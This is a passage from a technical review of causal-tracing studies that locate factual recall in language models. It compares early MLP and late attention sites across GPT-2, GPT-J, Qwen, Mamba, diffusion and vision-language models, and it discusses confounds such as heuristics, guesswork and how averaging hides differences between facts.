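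The hypothesis locates a fact in MLP modules, in middle layers, and at the last subject token. The average results for these facts in GPT-2 XL directly support all three parts. At that token, MLP windows have much stronger effects than attention windows, their effects peak around layers 17 and 18, and severing the MLP modules removes the effect of low-layer states. "Middle" is a loose description, since the best window, layers 13 to 22, is entirely in the lower half of the model.

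The claim about what the MLPs output goes further than the evidence. Each trace measures the probability of one correct answer to one prompt. If the MLPs at "le" recalled properties of the Space Needle in general, their outputs should also contain its architect and opening year, but the traces did not look for these. Meng and colleagues note that their hypothesis is consistent with an earlier proposal by Geva and colleagues that MLPs act as key-value memories. That is a reason to find the interpretation plausible, but the traces do not test it separately.

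The claim that the outputs add up is partly true by definition, because every module adds its output to the running total. The substantive part is that several MLPs each supply some of what the answer needs, which the negligible effects of single MLP outputs support. If a chain of MLPs passed intermediate results upward and only the last one produced the city, restoring its output should have been enough.

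The MLPs' contributions may still depend on one another. The output of the MLP in layer 17, for example, might depend on what layers 14 to 16 have already added. The window experiment cannot reveal such a dependence because it inserts all ten outputs ready-made from the clean run. The severing experiment does not settle the question either, because a state restored at a higher layer already includes the outputs of more MLPs. Severing the remaining ones would therefore do less damage whether the MLPs had worked independently or built on each other.

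Meng and colleagues interpret the change between low and high layers as a switch, beginning at around layer 18, from MLP outputs that act as keys to outputs that act as values. Outputs from lower layers would mainly help higher MLPs find the right information, while outputs from higher layers would supply it. This interpretation fits the results, but the severing experiment measured only how much each restored state depended on the MLPs above it, not whether the layers have these separate roles.

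The evidence for the final step, copying by attention, is also partial. The late site shows that attention outputs at the last token, around layer 32, carry information needed for the answer. Restoring those outputs does not reveal which token the information came from. Attention at "of" may draw on "le" directly, or on "in" or "city" if attention in lower layers has already moved the information there. The traces also do not show that attention only copies. It could select the city from a larger set of properties, or transform what it receives. For this step, Meng and colleagues cite earlier work by Elhage and colleagues, which found that attention can copy information between tokens.

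Finally, the step from recall to storage goes beyond any causal trace, because tracing leaves the weights alone.

### Could any middle layer hold any fact?

Meng and colleagues also suggest that the choice and arrangement of individual layers within the middle range have no further special role. They conjecture that any fact "could be equivalently stored in any one of the middle MLP layers".

This claim is about what the layers could hold, and it does not imply that a trained model keeps each fact in a single layer. The traces suggest that GPT-2 XL does not, because restoring one MLP output generally had almost no effect. Training may spread a fact over several layers even if one would have been enough.

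The argument for the conjecture comes mainly from a different experiment, a study of layer order in BERT by Zhao and colleagues. According to Meng and colleagues, it found that swapping two adjacent layers barely changed the model's behavior. If order matters so little, the layers may be doing similar work, and it may not matter which of them contains a given fact.

This argument has several gaps. BERT, unlike GPT-2 XL, does not process text from left to right. Adjacent layers also receive similar inputs, since each layer only adds to the running total, so swapping them may do little harm even if layers far apart could not replace each other. The MLP in layer 13 may receive a less complete representation of the subject than the one in layer 22, so it might not be able to retrieve a fact that layer 22 can. And a model that works with its layers reordered still has all of them, so the swap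 shows that a layer can work one place higher or lower, but not that its neighbor could hold the same facts.

The causal traces help little with any of this. If the middle layers were fully interchangeable and training used them equally, one might expect a flat profile across the middle range with a drop at either end, rather than the sharper peak one might expect if some layers had special roles. A window of ten layers blurs this difference, because moving it up by one layer replaces only one of the ten. Even a sharp peak would show only which layers the model uses, while the conjecture is about which layers it could use. Meng and colleagues therefore tested the conjecture by trying to write new facts into the weights of a single MLP in the middle of the model.

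## Does the same pattern appear in other models?

GPT-2 XL is an unusual model to generalize from because it has 48 layers for only 1.5 billion weights, while GPT-J has four times as many weights in 28 layers. Another model could share only part of GPT-2 XL's pattern. For example, it could depend on the last subject token but in lower layers, or depend on attention rather than MLPs at that token. Researchers have now traced facts in more than thirty models, and the importance of the last subject token has appeared more consistently than either the importance of the middle layers or the dominance of MLPs.

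### GPT models up to 20 billion weights

Meng and colleagues repeated their traces in four other models. GPT-2 Medium (334 million weights, 24 layers) and GPT-2 Large (774 million, 36 layers) are smaller versions of GPT-2 XL. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights, 44 layers) come from EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models. For the two EleutherAI models, they reused the prompts from GPT-2 XL but dropped any for which the EleutherAI model predicted a different object. They also scaled the noise to the size of each model's token embeddings, using a standard deviation of 0.025 in GPT-J and 0.03 in GPT-NeoX.

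The early site, MLP outputs at the last subject token, had strong effects in all four models, although the peak layer differed. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention again dominated at the last token of the prompt. The prompts for the two larger models covered only facts that GPT-2 XL also knows, so they probably favor famous facts.

In GPT-NeoX, restoring a hidden state at an earlier token of the subject made the correct answer less likely, whereas in smaller models such as GPT-2 XL it had little effect on average. Perhaps a clean "Space" followed by noise leads the model to some other name, but Meng and colleagues do not test this.

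The other difference, which matters more for the hypothesis, is that attention in the first few layers at the last subject token had a clearer effect in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights might hold more of the facts in these models, which would count against the claim that MLPs recall facts. Alternatively, they suggest that a network with fewer layers might have to collect the subject's name within a layer or two, so the same computation would produce a sharper peak.

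In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J for the same pattern, then used the result to edit thousands of facts at once. They traced 501 facts that GPT-J predicts correctly and again found the early attention effect. When they repeated the severing experiment, severing attention at the last subject token did not shift the curve of hidden-state effects, but severing the MLPs opened a large gap that narrowed after layer 8. They concluded that early attention gathers the tokens of the subject's name, and that MLPs in layers 3 to 8 then recall facts about the subject.

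As in GPT-2 XL, a flat curve from severing attention does not rule out that early attention is indispensable. When the state at "le" is restored below the layers that collect the name, attention there still draws on noised tokens, so severing it changes little. When the state is restored above those layers, it already contains the name, so severing attention again changes little.

The MLP result is more informative, because the states would not have lost so much of their effect if they had already contained the city. So in GPT-J, the evidence favors MLPs over attention as the modules that turn a collected name into information the model can use to answer. The caveat from GPT-2 XL still applies, since severed MLPs also add corrupted outputs.

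### The dispute over early attention in Qwen

Choe, Cho and colleagues re-examined the question in 17 left-to-right transformers in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). Five were GPT models (GPT-2 in four sizes and GPT-J), three were LLaMA models from Meta, and five were Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The other four were DeepSeek "distilled" models, which are Qwen or LLaMA models trained further on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. For each model, they ran three tests at the last subject token, using 100 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly.

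They began with ordinary restoration. GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B had their strongest effects in early MLP layers. Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it had notably high effects in early attention. Over the whole Qwen family the contrast is milder, since Choe and colleagues report that both attention and MLPs contribute there. To measure how far the effects cluster in a few layers, they computed a Gini coefficient, the statistic that economists use for income inequality:

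$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \left|\mathrm{AIE}'_i - \mathrm{AIE}'_j\right|}{2L\sum_i \mathrm{AIE}'_i}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\mathrm{AIE}'_i$ is the normalized average effect at layer $i$. The coefficient is 0 if every layer contributes equally, and close to 1 if a single layer contributes everything. It doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so a weak effect confined to one layer would score as high as a strong one. In the two small Qwen-based models, attention had a high coefficient, and its effect peaked in the fourth layer.

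The severing test pointed the other way. Choe and colleagues severed the layers in which each module's effect was most concentrated, and recorded how much of the average indirect effect disappeared:

| Model | Drop with MLPs severed | Drop with attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

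By this measure Qwen depends on attention less than GPT-2 XL does, and in the DeepSeek model severing attention changed nothing.

Choe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the severing method. They argue that information can take another route through attention when one is blocked, whereas an MLP works on a single token and offers no alternative route. They therefore used knockout, setting the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five neighboring layers, and collected the 50 tokens that the model then ranked highest. Their score, the "objects rate", is the percentage of these tokens that resemble a word from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Two words count as similar if their similarity, measured with a separate language model, is at least 0.7, which includes "combat" and "fight" (0.71) but narrowly excludes "movie" and "cinema" (0.68). Knocking out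 early MLPs sharply lowered the score in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the small Qwen and DeepSeek models, knocking out early attention also lowered it sharply.

They conclude from restoration and knockout together that Qwen models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention, but the evidence does not establish this. Knockout in a normal run stops attention from putting the name together, and a model that cannot identify the building in the prompt will stop producing words related to it, wherever its facts are stored. The blind spot in the GPT-J experiment would also produce the small drop from severing attention, without any detours around the severed layers. On this reading, Qwen's early attention puts the name together and its MLPs do most of the later processing, as Meng and colleagues suggested for GPT-J.

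Choe and colleagues tested a version of this reading. If early attention only joins the parts of a name, its effect should vanish when the name is a single token. They rewrote CounterFact prompts to get 100 with one-token subjects that all the models completed the same way, then repeated the restoration test. The effect in early attention persisted in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the related DeepSeek model, while in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B the effect was still larger in early MLPs. They take this as proof that the reliance on attention is intrinsic to Qwen.

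This result counts against the simple version of the name-assembly account. But attention at a token also takes input from that token itself, so in the clean run its output at a one-token subject such as "France" can carry a transformed copy of the starting vector for "France". When the experimenter puts this output into a run with a noised subject, the MLPs above may use it to identify the country and then recall the fact themselves. A high score for early attention could then mean only that Qwen's attention carries more of the subject's identity than LLaMA's does, not that it recalls the capital or the continent.

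The severing test would be worth repeating on the one-token prompts, since Choe and colleagues report only restoration for them. These names contain no other noised tokens, so attention above a restored state has clean input and the blind spot largely disappears. A big drop in Qwen would show that the answer depends on something attention does to the subject.

One could test whether the early attention outputs contribute to recall by restoring them while holding the MLP outputs at the same token at their corrupted values. The recovery should persist if attention retrieves the fact, but disappear if attention only identifies the subject for the MLPs. Another test would use attention outputs from a prompt about a Seattle landmark other than the Space Needle. Since the two landmarks share a city but are different subjects, these outputs should restore "Seattle" only if they contain the city.

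Two other groups have results on early attention, and neither result suggests that Qwen is a separate kind of model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced Qwen2.5-7B to compare it with a different type of network. They found an attention effect in its early layers but describe it as secondary to the MLP effect at the last subject token, which also appeared in LLaMA-3-8B. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, used gradients to estimate the importance of each module in several text models, including three LLaMA models. In every model, both early attention and early MLPs mattered at the subject's tokens. The model families may differ only in degree, and the difference may depend on the measure used.

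A model's family doesn't reliably predict the result either. Choe and colleagues found an early attention effect in GPT-2 Large that is missing from GPT-2 Medium and not prominent in GPT-2 XL. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoration showed no clear attention effect at the last subject token, but knocking out early attention lowered the objects rate. These two results don't contradict each other if knockout simply destroys the subject's name. Results for the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model based on Qwen were inconsistent, and Choe and colleagues leave them to future work. The other distilled models mostly resembled the models they came from, so the pattern seems to arise in the original training and survive further training on reasoning.

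The cause of the difference is unknown. Having few layers does not explain an early attention effect, because Qwen-2.5-14B has one with 48 layers, as many as GPT-2 XL, and GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers but no clear effect. Choe and colleagues also compared the width of the MLPs, the number of attention heads, the type of attention and the vocabulary. LLaMA-3.1-8B has wider MLPs than Qwen-2.5-14B (14,336 neurons per layer against 13,824), a similar vocabulary size (128,256 tokens against 152,064) and the same memory-saving variant of attention, yet it behaves like GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues did not vary the training data, and comparing separate models from different companies cannot isolate the effect of any single design choice.

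### Larger models and other languages

The largest models with published traces of this kind appear to be Gemma-2-27B, Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, in which Schut and colleagues traced facts about cities. Mixtral has the most weights of the four, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several alternative MLPs (the experts) and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Outside researchers cannot trace models whose developers do not release the weights, because tracing requires access to every internal activation.

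All four models had two regions of strong effects, one at the subject's tokens in the middle layers and one later. The layers were similar across prompt languages. The early and late sites therefore also appear in networks far larger than GPT-NeoX, although this was shown only for one narrow kind of fact, averaged over pairs of countries and cities.

Unlike Meng and colleagues, Schut and colleagues suggest that the model may identify which entity the prompt is about in the middle-layer region and recall the attribute in the later one. As in GPT-2 XL, restoring hidden states cannot show which interpretation is right. Severing the MLPs would help in a transformer with ordinary MLPs. In Mixtral, the results would be harder to interpret because noise in the name can change which experts the router picks as well as what they compute.

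*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) traced MLP and attention outputs separately in three multilingual models, restoring windows of about 12% of the layers. EuroLLM had an early MLP site at the last subject token. mT5, which has a separate encoder that reads the whole prompt in both directions, also had this site, but it covered all the encoder's layers, and the first subject token mattered almost as much as the last. XGLM had no early MLP site, even for prompts in English. Narrow windows alone do not explain the missing site in XGLM, because windows of similar size revealed the site in EuroLLM.

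XGLM is the clearest exception among left-to-right transformers. It still had a late site, so information about the subject reached the end of the prompt, possibly through many weak contributions or through tokens other than the last in the subject's name.

At the late site, all three models depended on MLPs as well as attention, whereas attention dominates there in GPT-2 XL. Attention alone could copy a finished answer to the end of the prompt, so the MLPs may be selecting the word for the answer in the right language, or doing some of the recall that the original hypothesis places at the subject tokens.

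### Networks without attention or without a reading order

The early site might exist simply because the last subject token is the first position where the complete name is available. Networks that have the same reading order but no attention or MLPs help to test this idea, as do networks that have both modules but no reading order.

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced Mamba-2.8b, which belongs to a family of networks called state-space models. Such a network moves through the text from left to right and carries a compressed memory of what came before, where a transformer looks back at each earlier token. Every layer is the same kind of block and adds one output to the hidden state:

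$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + o_i^{(l)}, \qquad o_i^{(l)} = W_o^{(l)}\left(s_i^{(l)} \otimes g_i^{(l)}\right)$$

The vector $s_i^{(l)}$ brings in information from earlier tokens, much as attention does. The gate vector $g_i^{(l)}$ depends on token $i$'s own hidden state and multiplies $s_i^{(l)}$ entry by entry ($\otimes$), controlling how much of it passes. The matrix $W_o^{(l)}$ turns the product into the block's output.

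Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the subject with another one instead of adding noise. For a prompt about the sport that Michael Jordan played, the corrupted run used Pelé instead, and they measured how far restoring each hidden state brought back "basketball". Across 400 facts, hidden states had strong effects at the last subject token in early-to-middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. States at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect up to layer 46 (counting from 1) and restored the answer in full above it.

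Mamba's components did not divide between the early and late sites as MLPs and attention do in transformers. The attention-like $s$ mattered only at the late site, which is also where attention mostly matters in GPT-2 XL. But no component matched transformer MLPs in having a strong effect at the early site alone. The gates had more effect there than at the late site, but their effects were very weak. The severing results were also mixed. At the last subject token, blocking any of $o$, $g$ or $s$ reduced the effect of states below about layer 27, with $o$ mattering most and $s$ least. Blocking $o$ removes the whole output of the block, so it has to matter at least roughly as much as its parts. The token and depth involved in recall look similar in Mamba and transformers, but these results don't clearly show which Mamba module recalls the fact.

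Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that training a model to predict text from left to right produces the early site, whatever the architecture. The last subject token is the first point where recognizing the subject is both possible and useful. This explanation gives no reason to expect the early site at that token in a model that does not read text in a fixed order.

Park and Jo's experiments allow a test of this. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text using the words on both sides, so every token of "The Space Needle" can draw on the full name and the rest of the prompt. The model writes by replacing a row of masks over several steps. Park and Jo traced two such models, each alongside a left-to-right model of the same size: LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. They appended eight masks to the prompt, added noise to the subject, and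 measured the answer's probability at the first mask in a single pass.

Both diffusion models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights, so its pattern could simply be inherited from a left-to-right model. LLaDA was trained from scratch, so its result is stronger evidence. Left-to-right processing evidently isn't necessary for a model to have some preference for the last subject token, although the LLaDA result doesn't explain what else causes it.

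The preference was much weaker in LLaDA and Dream, however. Park and Jo divided each model's facts into three groups by the clean probability of the answer, and recorded the peak fractional effect in each group. The peaks ranged from 17% to 31% in LLaDA, compared with 65% to 86% in LLaMA, and from 34% to 53% in Dream, compared with 69% to 77% in Qwen. Differences in confidence do not explain these gaps. Among facts with similar clean probabilities, LLaDA's peak was still only 18% to 57% of LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% of Qwen's.

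Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. The lower peak from restoring a single state could also have a simpler cause. As in a GPT model, the restored state at "le" and the states at the words after it take in noise from the rest of the name in every later layer. In a bidirectional network, each noised token can also be affected by everything that follows it, so the corruption has more ways to spread back. Knockout avoids this problem because it uses normal runs, without added noise. When Park and Jo set MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in windows of ten layers, the ranking of the windows correlated with the traces at 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. This supports the depth of the site, but not the claim about how widely recall is spread.

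They also traced three other pairs of models. In five of these six models, the effect was strongest at the last subject token. The exception was DiffuGPT-m, a diffusion model trained from GPT-2 Medium's weights, where it was strongest at the first. In GPT-2 Medium it was strongest at the last, so training a model for a new task can change which token of the subject's name has the strongest effect.

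### When the subject is an image

Most vision-language models combine an image encoder with an existing text model. An adapter converts the encoder's output into vectors that the text model receives in place of words. If a user shows the model a photograph of a glacier and asks which country it is in, the text doesn't name the glacier, so the model must first identify it from the image. Venhoff and colleagues asked whether the model can still use the early MLPs that handle written names.

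Many models answer such questions worse than the text models inside them. Venhoff and colleagues tested 14 models and counted only questions for which the model had correctly identified the picture. Eleven did worse with the image than with the name. LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy fell from 44% to 28%, while Gemma-3-12B's did not fall and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell by only two points.

The researchers then added noise to either the name or the image and estimated the importance of every attention and MLP module by multiplying the gradient at its output by the difference between its clean and corrupted outputs. With a written name, the text models had an early site at the subject's tokens and a later one at the end of the prompt. With an image, three LLaVA-type models had only the later site, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept both. This may be because the LLaVA-type models seem to recognize what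 an image shows only after the layers that would have recalled facts about it. A simple classifier could not tell what the image showed from their early layers, and its accuracy rose sharply only between the middle and late ones. In Gemma and Qwen, it did well throughout.

If so, supplying the missing early-MLP outputs should help. For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that it answered wrongly and its text model answered correctly. They ran the text model on the written name, recorded the outputs of its early MLPs, and inserted them among the image tokens of the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. Copying the LLaVA model's own later states back into earlier layers, so that the early MLPs process an image the model has already recognized, corrected 13%.

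This is some of the better evidence that early MLP outputs carry something factual recall needs, because the experiment repaired a real failure rather than one created with noise. But the researchers chose the insertion point with a gradient calculation that favored the text model's prediction, so part of the advantage over random positions may come from that search. The text model had also received the name as input, so its MLP outputs could have supplied the identity of what the picture showed without containing the country. Copying later states back worked poorly, which is evidence against this second possibility, but only weak evidence, since early layers may not be able to use vectors in the format of later ones.

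### How deep is "middle"?

The word "middle" comes from GPT-2 XL, and few later studies give their peaks as numbers. The table lists those that do, along with the layers that the mass-editing paper selected in GPT-NeoX:

| Model | Layers | Layers singled out at the last subject token | Share of depth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 15 | 33% | Strongest hidden state |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 13–22 | 29–48% | Strongest MLP window |
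| GPT-J | 28 | 3–8 | 14–32% | Largest loss from severing MLPs |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 | 6–10 | 16–25% | MLPs selected for editing |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | Fourth layer | 14% | Most concentrated attention effect |

The shares are calculated from the published layer numbers, and 33% means a third of the way up the model. Meng and colleagues count layers from 0 for GPT-2 XL. The same numbering is assumed for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX because the mass-editing paper used the earlier tracing code; counting from 1 would lower their shares by two to four points. Choe and colleagues write "fourth layer", but they also number layers from 0, so they may mean the fifth, which would be 18%.

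The rows use different measurements, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the layers singled out after GPT-2 XL all lie in the lowest third of their networks. Other researchers' descriptions mostly agree. Park and Jo place the site in "early-to-mid" layers, and Venhoff and colleagues refer to early MLPs. Choe and colleagues use "early" even for GPT-2 XL, whose layers Meng and colleagues called "middle". But Schut and colleagues, who used the largest models, place the effect at the subject in the middle layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues describe Mamba's site as "middle" in one place and "early-middle" in another.

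The lower third is thus a better first guess than the middle for an untested model, but still a rough one. The ten-layer window that Meng and colleagues used covers 21% of GPT-2 XL and 36% of GPT-J, so the trace locates recall less precisely in a shallow network. A peak also does not rule out other routes to the answer, and work on LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3 has found several sets of layers that are each sufficient to recall the same fact.

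## Does the pattern hold for every fact and every kind of prompt?

The early site appears in averages, but the original study's appendix includes individual facts that lack it. In GPT-2 XL, the token that mattered most for Windows Media Player was "Windows", at the start of the name, and for Madame de Montesson it was "Madame". Meng and colleagues also found that when the model made a low-confidence guess, no subject token was decisive.

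The model can answer correctly from one word in each name. "Windows" is enough to identify Microsoft as the developer, whatever product name follows. "Madame" strongly suggests a French person, which is enough to guess a country, a language or perhaps a city. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the model has stored anything about this particular person or product.

### What an average over 1,000 facts hides

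An average effect of 8.7 points at the last subject token could mean that almost every fact gains about 8.7 points there. It could also mean that half of the facts gain 17.4 points and the other half gain nothing. If a sample consists of several groups of facts, and group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of it, then

$$\mathrm{AIE} = \sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{AIE}_g$$

and a single group with a strong effect can produce a peak in the overall average.

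Averaging also makes exceptions hard to see because it aligns tokens by their role in the prompt. Typical facts all contribute at the last subject token, while atypical facts are spread over other positions, so they lower the main peak a little without forming their own. Low-confidence guesses hardly affect an unnormalized average, even if there are many. The average also hides differences in the peak layer, which Hase and colleagues found varied widely across 652 facts in GPT-J.

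### Recall, heuristics and guesses

To find out which facts produce the early site, one has to sort them before averaging. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, did this for GPT-2 XL and for two Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They point out that a model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it knows where the author was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. For each model, they built four groups of prompts:

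| Group | Subject | Prediction | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Real and well known | Correct, stable across wordings, no sign of a shortcut | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore |
| Heuristics | Invented | Stable across wordings, with one kind of shortcut | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": Ukraine |
| Guesswork | Real but obscure | A plausible type of answer that appears for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia |
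| Ordinary text | Subject of a Wikipedia article | A continuation that is not a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the |

A prediction counted as stable if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. The researchers estimated how well known a subject was from Wikipedia page views in 2019. They tested for three shortcuts:

- The answer overlaps with the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL gave "Hell" as the origin of the invented Olre Hellspirit.
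- The name alone suggests the answer. To test this, they asked the model in which city or country the name was common.
- The rest of the prompt suggests the answer, so that the model still ranks it highly when "He", "She" or "It" replaces the subject.

They then traced 1,000 prompts from each group and divided each indirect effect by the total effect. In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall had a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. Guesses and ordinary text depended mainly on late layers at the last token of the prompt. For heuristics, no position was decisive, although the last subject token had more effect than in ordinary text. Results from the Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

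When Saynova and colleagues mixed 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristic prompts and 330 guesses, the average effect again peaked at the early site, on the last subject token. A researcher who saw only this average might conclude that the model recalls facts there, even though 67% of the prompts came from groups without a clear peak at that token. The peak was weaker when every prompt had equal weight, as expected if the exact-recall prompts were producing it.

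These results support Meng and colleagues' account, but for a narrower set of answers. They also make it less likely that the early site is an artifact of adding noise to a name, because the researchers added noise to names in all four groups.

The groups differ in more than how the model reaches its answer, though. The filters for exact recall excluded answers that the model would also favor after "He" or "It", so the remaining answers had to depend on the subject. This selection favors strong effects somewhere in the name, although it doesn't determine which token or layer matters. Saynova and colleagues also note that exact-recall predictions generally have higher probabilities. Their main results come from the most confident predictions in each group, and the last token of the prompt mattered more when they traced the least confident ones. Some of the difference between the groups may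 therefore reflect confidence. The GPT-2 XL sample is also less varied than it seems, because its 1,322 exact-recall prompts cover only 191 facts, with about seven wordings each.

A second experiment, without noise, also separated the groups. Saynova and colleagues blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the subject, in windows of nine layers. The answer's probability fell by up to about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text. For heuristics it did not fall overall. This makes sense when the rest of the prompt suggests the answer, but a guess based on a Korean-sounding name has to depend on the name. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of such guesses only slightly, which the researchers say needs further analysis. Attention may already have moved the relevant information from the name to the words after it.

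A single trace gives some evidence of how the model reached its answer, but it can't show this reliably. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify the group from the effects at the first and last tokens of the subject and the last token of the prompt. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. These figures are somewhat inflated if paraphrases of the same fact appeared in both the training and the test data. For GPT-2 XL, the classifier misclassified 52 of 250 exact-recall prompts as heuristics.

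### How many of the original facts were recalled?

Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, compared with the 1,000 facts in the original averages. Their filters flagged 510 prompts that the model may have answered using a heuristic. The prompt's wording suggested the answer in 335 of these, the subject's name did in 155, and both did in 20. About 365 subjects had fewer than 1,000 page views, which makes it unlikely that the model had memorized the fact. About 478 prompts, or 40%, had a well-known subject and no detected heuristic.

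That share is only a rough estimate of how often the model recalled a fact. The filters detect whether a shortcut was available, not whether the model used it. For example, a filter would flag the answer that a person with a Japanese name is a Japanese citizen, even if GPT-2 XL had recalled that person's citizenship. The filters also miss some shortcuts. GPT-2 XL confidently connected the invented Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, but no filter caught it. This example blurs the distinction between recall and heuristics, since the model seems to have recalled a fact about someone else. It may similarly have recalled who makes Windows when it made its prediction for Windows Media Player.

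Some of the CounterFact prompts are poor tests of recall because the words that GPT-2 XL had added to them could reveal the answer. One prompt ends with "professionally plays the sport of ice", which makes "hockey" the obvious answer for any player. In 22 cases, adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely. Eight prompts contained the word "not", so the supposedly correct answer completed a false or reversed statement, such as the claim that the language used by Louis Bonaparte is not French.

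Saynova and colleagues do not claim to prove that the original averages mix several mechanisms. They could not identify guesses in their audit, because CounterFact has only one suitable prompt per fact and their test for guesswork needs several wordings. But the sample clearly included prompts that GPT-2 XL could complete without having learned the fact, and the mixing experiment shows that researchers could not have detected these cases from an early site in the average.

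### Verbatim completion

A model can also complete a prompt correctly by continuing a string that appeared often in its training data. After "Make America Great", it can predict "Again" from the wording alone. This also relies on memory, but it doesn't require recalling a property of a subject.

An informal experiment with GPT-2 XL compared about 40 prompts of three kinds, adding noise to a single token and restoring one hidden state at a time. The strong effects of restoring a state moved from the noised token to the last token at around layers 7 to 13 for strings such as ".co.uk" or the digits of pi, layers 15 to 22 for stock phrases in plain English, and layers 25 to 35 for factual statements, such as that the capital of Wales is Cardiff. The range for factual statements is close to the attention window that Meng and colleagues found at the last token.

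If this holds more widely, information about a subject stays at its own token longer when the model recalls a fact than when it continues a familiar string. This would fit the idea that layers at the subject's token must first compute its properties. But the sample was small, the noise was much stronger than in the original study, and the model was usually more confident about the familiar strings. Factual prompts also tended to have more words between the noised token and the end, though a few checks suggested this distance made little difference.

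### Grammar as a comparison

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to the original account in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*. They argue that MLPs store patterns of word use that should not be called "knowledge", and that models may process facts and grammar in the same way. As evidence, they used causal tracing on both in GPT-2 XL.

Niu and colleagues took their factual example from the original paper. In this trace, MLP outputs had strong effects at both the early site and the late site, where attention is supposed to dominate. When they averaged over many facts, they did find the separation between early MLPs and late attention, but MLPs still had a weaker effect at the late site. They conclude that the example is not a negligible anomaly and that the pattern is less stable than Meng and colleagues thought.

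To test grammar, the experimenters used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is correct. After "Tracy praises those lucky", the model should prefer "guys" to "guy", so they treated the determiner "those" as the subject and added noise to it. The usual division between early MLPs and late attention did not appear. When a verb had to agree with its subject, the two sites were less distinct and the order of the modules was reversed, with attention effects peaking around layer 25 and MLP effects in layers 30 to 35.

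Niu and colleagues say that the missing division does not distinguish grammar from facts, because many factual traces lack it too. This may be true of single traces, although they don't count how many lack it. In their averages, however, the early MLP site appears for facts but not in the same form for agreement. Showing that the early site is not specific to facts would require a task without facts that produces the same site, and these traces show nearly the opposite. Saynova and colleagues also found no such site when they traced ordinary text.

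That doesn't prove that the early site is specific to facts. A determiner such as "those" is a single common word whose meaning includes its grammatical number. The network has no name to assemble and no property to look up, so attention could transfer that information from almost any layer. The early site could be a response to long names in general. A fairer comparison would use prompts in which the model has to identify a name of several tokens without recalling anything about its bearer, such as prompts that require it to repeat the name.

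Niu and colleagues have better evidence about the neuron-scoring method of Dai and colleagues. When they applied it to grammatical agreement in BERT, it identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", both in the upper layers, where it also finds most of its "knowledge neurons". Setting these neurons to zero shifted the probabilities of singular and plural words but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and the wrong form. The method clearly responds to more than facts, but this result does not carry over to causal tracing, which intervenes on different activations and gave different results for facts and grammar.

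### Damaging the relation

Standard causal tracing adds noise only to the subject, so it measures only paths that start there. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead left the subject intact in prompts such as "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", added noise to the relation, and restored MLP and attention outputs as usual.

Almost all of the effect was at the last relation token, which was also the last token of the prompt. Averaged over all layers, restoring outputs there raised the answer's probability by 2.23 points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 points in GPT-J, compared with at most 0.06 points at any other token in either model. In Llama 2, the increase was only 0.06 points, compared with at most 0.02 at any other token.

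Much of this contrast follows from the experiment's design. A large effect at the last token is expected here, as it was at the late site. The near-zero effect at the subject does not show that the subject is unimportant, because no noise was added to its name. Noise in the relation can reach the subject only when part of the relation comes before it, as in the Breitman prompt.

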